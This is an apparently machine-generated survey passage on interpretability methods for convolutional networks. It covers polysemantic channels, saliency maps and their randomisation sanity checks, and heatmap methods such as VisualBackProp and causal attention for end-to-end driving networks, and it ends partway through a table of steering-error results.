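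These alterations are deliberate, so they matter most to an outside auditor who receives a network from a company with something to hide. But Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They synthesised an image for each class and compared its activations with those of photographs from the same class. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for a synthesised cat were about as different from those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of other classes were. They became more similar only in the last third. The test covered one synthesis method and only images for the final outputs, so results might differ for channels in the middle of a network.

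Two channels can respond most to the same image and still respond differently to others. Suppose their scores are 2a + 5b and 5a + 2b, where a and b are pixels between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Both scores peak at 7 when both pixels are white and fall to 0 when both are black, but when a is white and b is black, the first score is 2 and the second is 5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the highest and lowest activations and the images that produce them cannot guarantee a better prediction for other images than guessing the midpoint of those two activations. A better guarantee requires much stronger assumptions about the network.

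The proof concerns the worst case, so it does not contradict the experiments, in which people did better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images, always alongside photographs from a dataset, to form hypotheses, and using other methods to confirm those hypotheses.

### Channels with several meanings

Some channels respond to things that have nothing obvious in common. *Feature Visualization* shows one in InceptionV1 that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Such channels are called polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network can represent more concepts than it has channels by spreading them over combinations of channels.

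Suppose one channel responds to clocks and cauliflowers, and another responds to clocks and beaks. The next layer can detect a clock when both are active, a cauliflower when only the first is, and a beak when only the second is, so two channels represent three concepts. The scheme fails when a cauliflower and a beak appear in the same place, but this hardly ever happens. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists other possible reasons why a channel responds to unrelated things, including noise and training methods that favour few active channels.

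Both kinds of preferred image are harder to interpret when a channel is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. The nine photographs that activate the channel most may all show one concept, and a synthesised image may blend two. Network Dissection labels each channel with only its highest-scoring concept, so the label omits the others.

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, split polysemantic channels in two. Their main example is a channel in ResNet-50 that responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. For each class, they measured how much every channel in the preceding layer contributed to this channel's activation. They consider a channel polysemantic if the two lists of contributions have a cosine similarity below 0.5. For clocks and cauliflowers, it was 0.47.

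They then inserted a layer with three modified copies of the channel. The first copy lacks the inputs that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the second lacks those that matter mainly for clocks. Both include the shared inputs, so the network subtracts a third copy, which contains only the shared inputs, to avoid counting them twice. If clock inputs contribute 5 to an activation, shared inputs 2 and cauliflower inputs 0, the copies give 7, 2 and 2. The network computes 7 + 2 − 2 = 7, the same activation as before.

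Across all the polysemantic channels found in the penultimate layer, the first copy's activation averaged 114% of the original for its own class and −9% for the other. The second copy's figures were 125% and −21%. The separation wasn't perfect, as faint cauliflower patterns remained in the synthesised image for clocks. The method also needs class labels for whole images and handles two concepts at a time. A segmentation network would therefore need a version that measures contributions separately for each target region.

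Sparse autoencoders, which became popular for studying language models, leave the channels alone and look for a new set of units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a layer's activations, v, into a much longer list of numbers, h, and then reconstructs the activations as v̂. As *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) explains, training minimises

‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σ_m |h_m|

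The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, while the second pushes most of the numbers in h towards zero. Ideally, each remaining number then stands for one concept. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found less overlap between concepts in the new units than in the original ones, but some units still had several meanings. Hesse and colleagues object that the reconstruction only approximates the original network and doesn't explain its individual channels.

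When people have already outlined the objects in a dataset, as in Cityscapes, a researcher can start from the concept instead. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes a method that learns a weighted combination of channels whose map matches the outlines of a chosen concept. The method can find a concept that no single channel represents. But a good match, like a good score in Network Dissection, doesn't show that the network uses the combination.

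*C-DFF* (2026), a method for validating driving perception in simulation, uses the 19 Cityscapes classes instead of named channels. It pools a map of the evidence behind a network's output over these classes, using a 16 × 16 grid. The result can show that the evidence lies mostly on cars or on road, but not which pattern the network detected there. Each grid cell also receives only one label, even though the cells are large enough to contain both a thin pole and the road behind it.

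Relevance can help interpret a polysemantic channel in a particular image. Hesse and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Dreyer and others that groups a channel's responses by the earlier channels that produced them, so that each group corresponds to one concept. Suppose a channel that raised the car logit over the dark patch responds to both car bodies and wet asphalt. Its preferred images would show both, but the earlier channels active over the patch could indicate which one it had detected there.

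## Gradient maps and the test of randomising the weights

A gradient map, often called a saliency map, is a heatmap of how much a slight change to each pixel would change the target score. It shows which pixels of a particular photograph affect a particular label. Activation maps and preferred images don't show this because they describe channels.

### How sensitive the score is to each pixel

The gradient of a score S at a pixel is the rate at which S changes with that pixel's value while every other pixel stays the same. A colour pixel has three gradients, one each for red, green and blue. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) drew the largest of the three, ignoring its sign:

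G(i, j) = max_c |∂S / ∂x_c(i, j)|

where x_c(i, j) is the value of colour c at the pixel in row i and column j. If G is 3 at some pixel, changing one of its colours by 0.01 can change the score by about 0.03. Without the sign, the map doesn't show whether brightening the pixel would raise the score or lower it.

A program computes all the gradients together by backpropagation:

1. Run the photograph through the network and record every activation.
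2. Set the gradient to 1 for the target logit and to 0 for all other logits.
3. Work back towards the image one layer at a time. A convolution passes each gradient back to the numbers that its filter covered, multiplied by the filter's weights, and adds up the gradients that arrive at the same place. Max pooling passes a gradient only to the largest activation in each block. ReLU passes it only where its input was positive.
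4. Draw the gradients that reach the image as a heatmap.

For the dark patch mislabelled as car, the target score is a sum of logits, so step 2 sets the gradient to 1 for the car logit at every pixel of the patch. Opposite effects on these logits can then cancel. If brightening a pixel on the van's bumper raises the car logit at one place in the patch and lowers it equally at another, the map is dark at that pixel, even though the pixel affects both logits.

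Simonyan and colleagues tested whether gradients fall on the object by entering a 2013 ImageNet competition for locating objects. They used the brightest and darkest parts of each map as starting points for a program that separates an object from its background by colour, then drew a box around the result. All five guesses allowed per image were wrong for 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry. Their network had learned only from labels for whole images, so its gradients must have carried a good deal of information about location. It is hard to tell how much, because the colour program also helped place the boxes.

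### Sensitivity and contribution

A score can depend heavily on a pixel and still have a gradient of zero there. Suppose a pixel's brightness, a, runs from 0 to 10, and the score is

S = 5 − ReLU(5 − a)

The score rises from 0 to 5 as the pixel brightens from 0 to 5, then stays there. When the pixel's brightness a is 10, a small change in it has no effect on the score, so the gradient map is black at that pixel. But setting the pixel to 0 would reduce the score to 0. The score is saturated, which means the evidence already exceeds what is needed to reach the maximum.

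One attempted fix is to multiply each gradient by the pixel's value. This works for the earlier example S = 2a + 5b, where a was 10 and b was 0, because the products, 20 and 0, are exactly the pixels' contributions. It fails for the saturated score because the gradient is 0, and 10 × 0 is still 0.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, fixes this by averaging the gradient along a path. The path starts at a baseline image x̄, usually black, and brightens it in small steps until it becomes the photograph x. The value for pixel i is

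IG_i = (x_i − x̄_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + t(x − x̄)) / ∂x_i dt

In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5 and the pixel receives 10 × 0.5 = 5. The values over the whole image add up to the photograph's score minus the baseline's, so the map is conservative when the baseline scores zero.

Integrated gradients depends heavily on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, the factor x_i − x̄_i is zero for every black pixel, so the method would leave the darkest parts of the mislabelled patch blank even if their darkness was the reason for the label "car". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, lists this dependence among their common failures. It also warns that averaging over too few steps can miss important pixels, as the plain gradient does.

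Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, shares out the score itself. It starts with the target logit and divides it among the activations of the layer before, then divides each of those shares in the same way, until it reaches the pixels. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) write the basic rule as

R_j = Σ_i ( w_ij h_j / Σ_k w_ik h_k ) × R_i

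where h_j is an activation in the lower layer, w_ij is the weight that connects it to unit i above, and R is the share, or relevance, of each. Suppose three activations contribute 6, 2 and −4 to a unit whose activation and relevance are both 4. The basic rule gives them 6, 2 and −4. A popular variant, the z⁺ rule, divides the relevance among the positive contributions only, giving 3, 1 and 0. Both sets of shares add up to 4. In ReLU networks without added constants, the basic rule produces the same map as multiplying the gradient by the input, so the variants are what make LRP a distinct method.

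### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Gradient maps usually look speckled, with bright and dark pixels side by side. Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation give much cleaner pictures by changing how the signal passes back through each ReLU. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced the deconvolutional network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to show which patterns in an image excite a channel. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvolutional network treats convolution and max pooling as backpropagation does and differs only at ReLU. A year later, Springenberg and colleagues combined the ReLU rules of backpropagation and the deconvolutional network in guided backpropagation.

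The table shows four units in one layer. The forward input is the number that entered the ReLU when the network processed the photograph, and the incoming gradient is the number that the layer above passes back during backpropagation.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Incoming gradient | 1 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| Passed back by the plain gradient | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
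| Passed back by deconvolution | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed back by guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain gradient method passes the gradient back through each unit whose forward input was positive. Deconvolution ignores the forward input and passes back only positive gradients, so it sends a gradient of 2 through unit 2, which was inactive and could not have affected the score. Guided backpropagation requires both the forward input and the gradient to be positive, so it drops unit 3, which was active and lowered the score.

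Discarding negative gradients can erase the difference between two classes. Suppose the logit for car is 2h₁ − h₂, the logit for road is h₁ − 2h₂, and both units are active. The plain gradients are (2, −1) for car and (1, −2) for road. Guided backpropagation keeps only (2, 0) and (1, 0), so the two maps are identical after the usual rescaling to the same range of brightness.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, observed this in a real network. They gave VGG-16, an image classifier, a photograph of a tabby cat and drew maps for the network's highest logit and for several logits chosen at random. The gradient map changed greatly from one class to another, while the maps from deconvolution and guided backpropagation stayed almost the same. Saturated scores are also still a problem for both methods. *Explainable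 artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, praises the sharpness of guided backpropagation but notes that both, like the plain gradient, can give no weight to an input that the output depends on.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

People who judge heatmaps by eye are likely to prefer a sharp outline of a cat as an explanation for the label "cat". *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that do not rely on appearance. Both use the fact that a network's weights store what it has learned. If a method produces much the same map for a trained network and for one that has learned nothing, the map cannot explain what the trained network learned.

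Their first test replaced the learned weights with random numbers. In the main version, they started with the layer that produces the logits and worked down, randomising one more layer at each step and redrawing the map, until no learned weights were left. This took 17 steps for InceptionV3. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "coat", and trained a network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. Such a network has memorised its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They ran this test on small networks for handwritten digits and for pictures of clothing.

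They measured how similar two maps were in four ways:

- **Rank correlation with signs:** whether the two maps put the pixels in the same order, from most negative to most positive.
- **Rank correlation without signs:** the same comparison after making every value positive, which resembles what a person sees in an ordinary heatmap.
- **Structural similarity (SSIM):** whether small patches of the two maps have similar averages and similar patterns.
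- **Histograms of gradients:** whether edges in the two maps run in the same directions.

To calibrate these measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four measures were close to zero, so a clearly positive value indicates a real resemblance. The table gives the main results. The methods they tested included Grad-CAM, which combines the channels of a late layer into one coarse map.

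| Method | Weights randomised from the top | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into separate pieces |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Signs change at once, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes, but still covers most of the digit |

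Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test, and that guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. For example, for a network that estimates a child's age from X-rays of the skeleton, guided backpropagation produced practically the same picture with trained weights as with entirely random ones. A doctor would see clear outlines of bones in either picture, but could not tell from them whether the network had learned anything about age.

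Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input gave mixed results because both multiply by the pixel's value. In an image of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel is 0, so the map is 0 there whatever the weights are, and the digit remains visible in the map of any network. Randomising the weights scrambles which pixels count for the class and which count against it. The rank correlation of the signed values therefore falls to zero almost as soon as the top layers are random, while that of the absolute values stays high. Someone who looked only at brightness could easily mistake the map of an untrained network for a real explanation.

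### Why guided maps resemble drawings of edges

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image, without using a network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with several kinds of heatmap and found a striking resemblance, especially to guided backpropagation. An edge detector would fail both randomisation tests completely, yet its outline of a bird looks like a reasonable explanation for the label "bird".

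"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" traces part of the resemblance back to convolution itself, using a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel in this network depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In an even grey area, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. The set of active ReLUs changes at the border of an object, and the gradient changes with it, so even random filters make edges visible in the map.

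Nie and colleagues explain why guided backpropagation goes further and nearly redraws the photograph. They analysed a network with random weights that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a layer of logits. At each patch of the image, guided backpropagation adds up the filters that respond to the patch and have a positive weight for the chosen logit. Since the weights are random, requiring a positive weight picks about half the filters regardless of the image. The filters that respond to the patch all resemble it somewhat, and when many random filters are added together, their differences from the patch cancel out and leave the patch itself. The whole map is therefore close to the input image, whichever logit the researcher chose.

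The plain gradient also subtracts the filters with negative weights for the logit. These resemble the patch just as much, so the resemblance cancels too, leaving only noise. Nie and colleagues estimate that a close copy of a colour image needs no more than about a thousand 3 × 3 filters. Deconvolution gives noise in this simple network, but behaves much like guided backpropagation once the network includes max pooling.

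The proof doesn't apply directly to trained networks, because their filters are not random. Training concentrates the filters on certain kinds of patch. Patches that no filter responds to drop out of the map, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. That part probably looks like a line drawing because many early filters respond to edges.

Sixt and colleagues found a different fault in the z⁺ rule of LRP and in several methods that use it. Because the rule never passes back a negative number, applying it layer after layer gradually erases where the relevance came from. Suppose a network has two units in every layer. The rule passes 70% of unit A's relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, and it passes 40% of unit B's relevance to the first and 60% to the second. The table assumes the same shares in every layer.

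| Layers passed | All relevance starts at A | All relevance starts at B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% and 30% | 40% and 60% |
| 2 | 61% and 39% | 52% and 48% |
| 4 | 57% and 43% | 57% and 43% |

After four layers, the starting point no longer makes a visible difference. If A were the logit for car and B the logit for road, their heatmaps would look the same. Sixt and colleagues proved that long products of positive sharing tables generally behave this way, although convolution slows the effect because it shares relevance only among neighbouring positions.

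Their experiments agree with the proof. For a photograph containing a cat and a dog, the z⁺ rule gave almost identical maps for the two animals in VGG-16. They also ran the randomisation test on VGG-16, the deeper ResNet-50 and a small network, using 200 images. Of the methods they tested that replace the gradient with a different rule, only DeepLIFT passed. DeepLIFT sends back differences from a baseline image and lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues separated the two signs, DeepLIFT also lost information about the later layers, which is good evidence that negative relevance prevents this loss.

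*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps more favourably. It argues that they represent the information from the input that the network uses, rather than a score for each pixel, and notes that researchers have used them to find networks that rely on irrelevant features. If this is right, a guided map of the street could show that details of the van reach the later layers, but not that those details raise the logit for car.

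### Shifting the input without changing the network

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues devised a different test in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017). They add the same constant to every pixel and adjust the biases in the network's first layer to compensate. The adjusted network then gives exactly the same output for the altered photograph as the original network does for the original. Any difference between the two networks' maps must therefore come from the way the image is stored.

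The score S = 2a + 5b shows how a map can fail. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0, so the score is 2. Many programs centre pixel values around zero before training, for instance by subtracting 0.5. The pixels then become 0.5 and −0.5, and the matching network computes 2a + 5b + 3.5, which is still 2. The gradients are 2 and 5 in both versions. Gradient × input gives 2 and 0 for the original version but 1 and −2.5 for the centred one, so the second pixel changes from irrelevant to strongly negative. Integrated gradients gives the same conflicting answers if the baseline is 0 in both versions. If the baseline is black, which is 0 in the original version and −0.5 in the centred one, it gives 2 and 0 for both.

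Guided backpropagation passes the shift test because the shift changes neither the inputs to the ReLUs nor the gradients. It fails the randomisation test, so a method that correctly ignores the shift can still miss changes to the weights. The product of gradient and input has trouble with both tests.

The input-shift test is fair because the network provably treats the two inputs alike. Other tests alter a photograph slightly and check whether the map stays the same, but the alteration may well have changed what the network does. In an example from *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025), adding faint random noise to copies of an image made the network misclassify about half of them. A faithful map should change in such cases, so Kiourti and colleagues compare maps only for images that receive nearly the same logit, and train a separate generator to produce such images.

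### Objections to the randomisation test

The outcome of the test depends on how researchers measure similarity. Soon after the test appeared, Sundararajan and Taly pointed out that integrated gradients passes only if the measure keeps the signs of the values in the maps. In Adebayo and colleagues' results, Grad-CAM's maps changed about as little in structural similarity as those of guided backpropagation, even though Grad-CAM passed the test overall and guided backpropagation failed.

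In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show that structural similarity also rewards noise. For matching patches A and B of two maps, it is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is the average of a patch, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the maps are random noise, the covariance is about 0, and so is the SSIM. In this test a low similarity counts as good, so a method that drew random dots would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks have much in common with noise, which gives them an advantage over smoother maps that has nothing to do with explaining the network.

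Their other objection is that the test randomises from the top, so when only the upper layers are random, the lower layers still process the image as before. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful map has to leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16, randomised the rest five times, and drew LRP maps. Faces, hats and the outline of a fish stayed prominent each time, while the lake and the grass stayed dark.

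Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues calculated the probability that a group of weak activations contributes more to a unit with random weights than a group of strong ones does. If the groups are equally large and the strong activations are at least five times as high, their formula gives a probability of about 6% or less. Bright areas in the last layer with learned weights therefore usually stay bright in the map.

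Skip connections preserve even more of the signal when a layer is randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the logits before and after were still strongly correlated, because most of the signal bypassed that layer. The LRP map barely changed, which was correct, since the network's behaviour had barely changed. The same problem may well arise in a U-Net, which also has skip connections. If randomising the bottleneck leaves the labels in a street scene largely intact, an unchanged heatmap does not show that the visualisation method is bad.

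Binder and colleagues began their study because the results of the randomisation test conflicted with another kind of evidence. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients in a type of deletion test that blurred the regions each map marked as most important. This deletion test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one main object. The outline of that object may be a fairly good guide to what matters, even if the method would produce the same outline for any class. Outlines would be a much poorer guide in a street scene full of cars, signs and pedestrians.

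The images can also affect the result. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that some methods seem to fail because of the task. If a photograph contains a single object on a plain background, any map that highlights the object will look similar for a trained network and a random one. They built images that contain two things, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed the test, because they highlighted the thing that determined the label and gave visibly different maps for a random network.

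This result does not rule out that guided backpropagation is insensitive to class. Yona and Greenfeld compared separately trained networks, so their early filters may have differed, and a network trained only to classify the digit can learn early filters that hardly respond to the shape. Nie and colleagues found insensitivity across different logits of one network. That case matters more for a road scene, where a single network has to label the van, the asphalt and the pavement.

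Binder and colleagues still accept the principle that changing the weights should change the explanation. They recommend treating the test as a yes-or-no check and not using its scores to rank the methods that pass. Even a clear pass is weak evidence that a map is faithful, because a map can depend on the weights, as a faithful map must, and still be wrong. For example, reversing a gradient map so that the least sensitive pixels become the brightest would make it point to the wrong pixels. The reversed map would still pass, because randomising the weights would scramble it just as thoroughly as the original.

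### Later versions of the test

To fix the test, Binder and colleagues suggest measuring changes only at pixels to which the unrandomised layers respond, or leaving out the part of the map that skip connections carry. Both fixes require adjustments for each kind of network, so the test would lose its main advantage of working the same way for all of them. Randomising from the bottom layer upwards is simpler and destroys the strong early activations first.

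*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) used all three orders to test a method that explains why a network treats two inputs as similar. For maps of pictures of a bee and a fly, it reports rank correlations between −0.18 and 0.30 in eleven of the twelve combinations of layer and order. The correlation was 0.92 in the remaining case, where the researchers randomised one layer on its own, and a test using only one order could easily have missed it.

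The test also needs a standard for how much a map should change. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of weather-forecasting networks that are not convolutional, supplies one by comparing random networks with each other. It randomises all the weights at once, with five different sets of random numbers, and applies integrated gradients to each version. If maps from two random networks had a correlation of 0.5, and maps from the trained network and a random one did too, the trained network's map would be no more distinctive than another random network's. In the study, the trained network's maps always resembled those of random networks less than the random networks' maps resembled each other. The study also compared each map with the input, to check whether the method was mostly copying the input, and found almost no similarity in the spatial patterns.

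Other researchers have applied the test to new kinds of network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both randomisation tests to networks that find and label several objects in one image, a task closer to what a car must do than classifying a cropped sign. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises the weights of an image-classifying transformer from the top layer down. The maps changed greatly, but ordinary correlation showed more similarity than rank correlation did, so the choice of measure still affects the result.

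But the test has not become a standard requirement. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, cite it as a reason to doubt maps based on gradients and activations, but judge their own method by hiding and restoring parts of the image. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, compare more than a dozen kinds of map on VGG-16. Guided backpropagation beats integrated gradients on every measure when it is drawn at an early layer that they selected for good results. The measures cover whether a map falls on the labelled object, whether the score drops when the areas the map marks as brightest are removed from the image, and whether the map stays stable under small changes to the image. No measure involves randomising the weights, and a clean outline of the main object could do fairly well on all three.

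## Contribution maps for networks that steer a car

An end-to-end driving network takes a camera image and outputs a driving command, without separate programs to find lanes, cars or signs. The best-known example is PilotNet, a convolutional network that NVIDIA began developing in 2015. NVIDIA's engineers filmed the road from a moving car, recorded how the driver steered, and trained the network to predict the steering from the images.

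Early versions of PilotNet output a single number for each frame, the inverse of the turning radius. It is 0.02 on a bend with a radius of 50 metres and 0 on a straight road, and its sign distinguishes left from right. Engineers can't tell from a correct value whether the network followed the lane markings or a row of parked cars. The training data contain no labels for markings or cars, so there is no intermediate output that shows whether the network found them. The engineers also wanted to watch the network during test drives, so a heatmap had to keep up with live video.

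### How VisualBackProp combines the layers

Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, describe a heatmap that takes less computation than running the network itself. They assume that deep layers respond mostly to things that matter for the output, but on a coarse grid. Shallow layers have finer grids but respond to much that is irrelevant. VisualBackProp multiplies the two together, so that the deep layers select the relevant areas and the shallow layers supply the detail:

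1. Run the image through the network and keep the activations of every convolutional layer after ReLU.
2. Average the channels of each layer, which leaves one grid per layer.
3. Enlarge the deepest grid to the size of the next shallower one.
4. Multiply the two grids position by position.
5. Enlarge the product, multiply it by the next shallower grid, and repeat until the result is as large as the input image.
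6. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose the grids have only one row. The deep average is (1, 0) and the shallow average is (0, 3, 5, 0), where the 3 comes from a lane marking and the 5 from the edge of a shadow. Enlarging the deep average gives (1, 1, 0, 0), and multiplying this by the shallow average, position by position, gives (0, 3, 0, 0). The shadow produced the strongest shallow response, but it disappears because the deep layer did not respond there. The marking remains, and the map places it at one position instead of the two covered by the enlarged deep average.

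To enlarge a grid, the method copies each value to every position that the layer's filter covered and adds the copies where they overlap. With a filter three positions wide and a stride of two, (1, 1) becomes (1, 1, 2, 1, 1). The paper calls this step deconvolution, but unlike Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolutional network, the step sets every weight to 1 instead of using the weights the network learned.

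### Tests on road video and traffic signs

Bojarski and colleagues tested the method on video released by Udacity, an online education company. They selected 210,000 frames from the centre camera, recorded while the car was moving faster than 5 metres per second, and converted them to greyscale. They used 190,000 frames to train two networks to predict the angle of the steering wheel and kept 20,000 for testing. Each network has ten convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The input to one network covers about twice as much of the scene vertically as the input to the other.

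They first drew heatmaps of a single frame at six points in training, from a tenth of the way through the first pass over the data to the end of the 32nd pass. The lane markings emerged gradually. A method that only traced the edges in the image would have drawn much the same picture at every point, so the change is some evidence that the map reflects training.

The maps for the test frames were also sensible. When the left lane marking disappeared between two consecutive frames, the highlight moved to the right-hand marking. On a road striped with shadows, the map showed the markings only where they were visible between the shadows. It left out lines painted across the road, which are little use for steering. On a sharp turn that the network misjudged by about 21 degrees, the map highlighted a poor visual cue. Bojarski and colleagues describe this as a correlation between large errors and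 poor cues, but a few chosen frames can't establish a correlation.

The speed comparison is more solid. On the same graphics processor, VisualBackProp averaged 2.0 milliseconds per image, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the network's output among the pixels layer by layer. For video at 20 frames per second, LRP would use about half of the 50 milliseconds available for each frame, on a processor that might also have to run the network.

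For a classification task, the team trained a smaller network to assign images from the German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark to 43 classes. They compared the two methods' maps side by side by eye, as they had with the road video, and concluded that the results were very similar. They noted in a footnote that no standard measure of heatmap quality existed. Similarity to LRP's maps is also reassuring only to the extent that those maps are faithful.

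### What the product of activations leaves out

The paper includes a mathematical argument that VisualBackProp measures contribution. It treats the network as a system of pipes, in which each pixel sends a flow along many paths to the last convolutional layer. For a pixel with value x, it defines the true contribution as

φ(x) = x × Σ_P Π_(e∈P) ( w_e × a_e / (a_e + b_e) )

where P runs over the paths from the pixel and e over the connections in each path. The weight of a connection is w_e, a_e is the activation of the unit it leads to, and b_e is the amount that this unit's bias takes off its input. Bojarski and colleagues then prove that VisualBackProp computes

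φ_VBP(x) = c × x × Σ_P Π_(e∈P) a_e

where c is the same for every pixel. The activations are still there, but the weights have gone.

This omission matters because weights determine whether an activation raises or lowers the next unit's input. Suppose the left and right lane markings each produce an activation of 4, and the next layer multiplies the left one by +2 and the right one by −2. The left marking then adds 8 to the next unit's input and the right marking subtracts 8, but VisualBackProp treats them alike.

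Even the first formula stops at the last convolutional layer, so the heatmap does not depend on the three fully connected layers that turn that layer's activations into a steering angle. Reversing the signs of the final layer's weights and bias would make the car steer right wherever it had steered left, but every heatmap would stay the same. The heatmaps would also stay the same if all the weights of the fully connected layers were replaced with random numbers, as in the first steps of a randomisation test. VisualBackProp therefore cannot separate evidence for a left turn from evidence for a right turn.

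Bojarski and colleagues reply that the two formulas differ little when the filters are small, because few paths then lead from a pixel to the last layer. This is not convincing, since the first layer of their steering networks has 3 × 3 filters and 32 channels, so a single pixel can feed 288 activations in that layer alone. Even with few paths, leaving out one negative weight is enough to reverse the sign of a path. In another footnote, they suggest that the two formulas might rank pixels in nearly the same order, but leave this for later work.

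The maps are probably still useful for showing where the network responds at every depth. Training a network only to steer does little to make it carry irrelevant details into its last layers. But this is an inference, like those people draw from ordinary activation maps, and it also needs to be checked by changing the image and seeing whether the steering changes.

### Shifting the highlighted objects

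NVIDIA ran this check on PilotNet a year later. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) divided each image into two parts. The highlighted part contained every pixel whose heatmap value exceeded a threshold, plus a 30-pixel margin around it, and the background contained the rest. They then made three series of altered images by moving either the highlighted part, the background or the whole image sideways by increasing distances. For 200 images, they recorded the median change in the inverse turning radius.

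Shifting the highlighted part changed the steering in proportion to the distance shifted, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image did. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. The team concluded that the method finds the regions that matter most for steering.

The experiment improves on judging maps by eye because it measures the network's output. However, it doesn't compare the highlighted part with another region of the same size. This is a serious gap because the margin may be large relative to the image. According to NVIDIA's later report, early versions of PilotNet received images of only 209 × 65 pixels. If the 30-pixel margin refers to an image of that size, a single bright pixel becomes a region up to 61 pixels across, almost the full height of the image. The highlighted part could then include most of the road, and shifting that much of the image should change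 the steering whichever pixels the method had picked.

A simple edge detector, thresholded to cover the same area, would have been a good comparison. Lane markings, kerbs and the bottoms of parked cars all have strong edges, so shifting the edges might have changed the steering just as much. The experiment also moves all the highlighted objects together, so it can't show that the network used any particular one, such as the construction vehicle that the map highlighted in one scene and that the team believed had never appeared in the training data.

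### Masking attended regions one at a time

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested separate regions. They object that maps like VisualBackProp's give no formal measure of how a whole feature, as opposed to a pixel, affects the output. Their alternative starts with a network that produces its own map. Five convolutional layers turn an image of 80 × 160 pixels into a grid of 10 × 20 cells, with 64 activations in each cell. A further layer gives every cell i an attention weight α_i, and the network multiplies the cell's activations, x_i, by it:

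y_i = α_i × x_i, where Σ_i α_i = 1

The rest of the network receives only the weighted activations, so a cell with a weight of 0 cannot affect the current prediction through them. Even a cell with a large weight might not affect it. Kim and Canny explain that attention has to pass on anything that might be important, and later layers determine whether it affects the prediction. For example, their network attended to trees and bushes where road signs often stand.

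To find out which regions affected the steering prediction, they enlarged and smoothed the attention map and scattered 500 points over the image, with more points where attention was higher. A clustering program grouped the points into regions. They then set all the pixels in one region to zero, ran the network again, and measured how much worse the prediction became. They kept the regions that made a difference and deleted the others from the map.

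The experiments used about 16 hours of video, more than 1.2 million frames, from three sources. The table gives the average steering error on test frames for a network without attention and for three versions with it. Those three differ in how strongly training favoured widely spread attention.

| Source of video | Length | Error without attention | Error with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | about 7 hours | 2.54° | 2.44° to 2.56° |
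| Hyundai research centre | about 1 hour | 1.27° | 1.18° to 1.25° |
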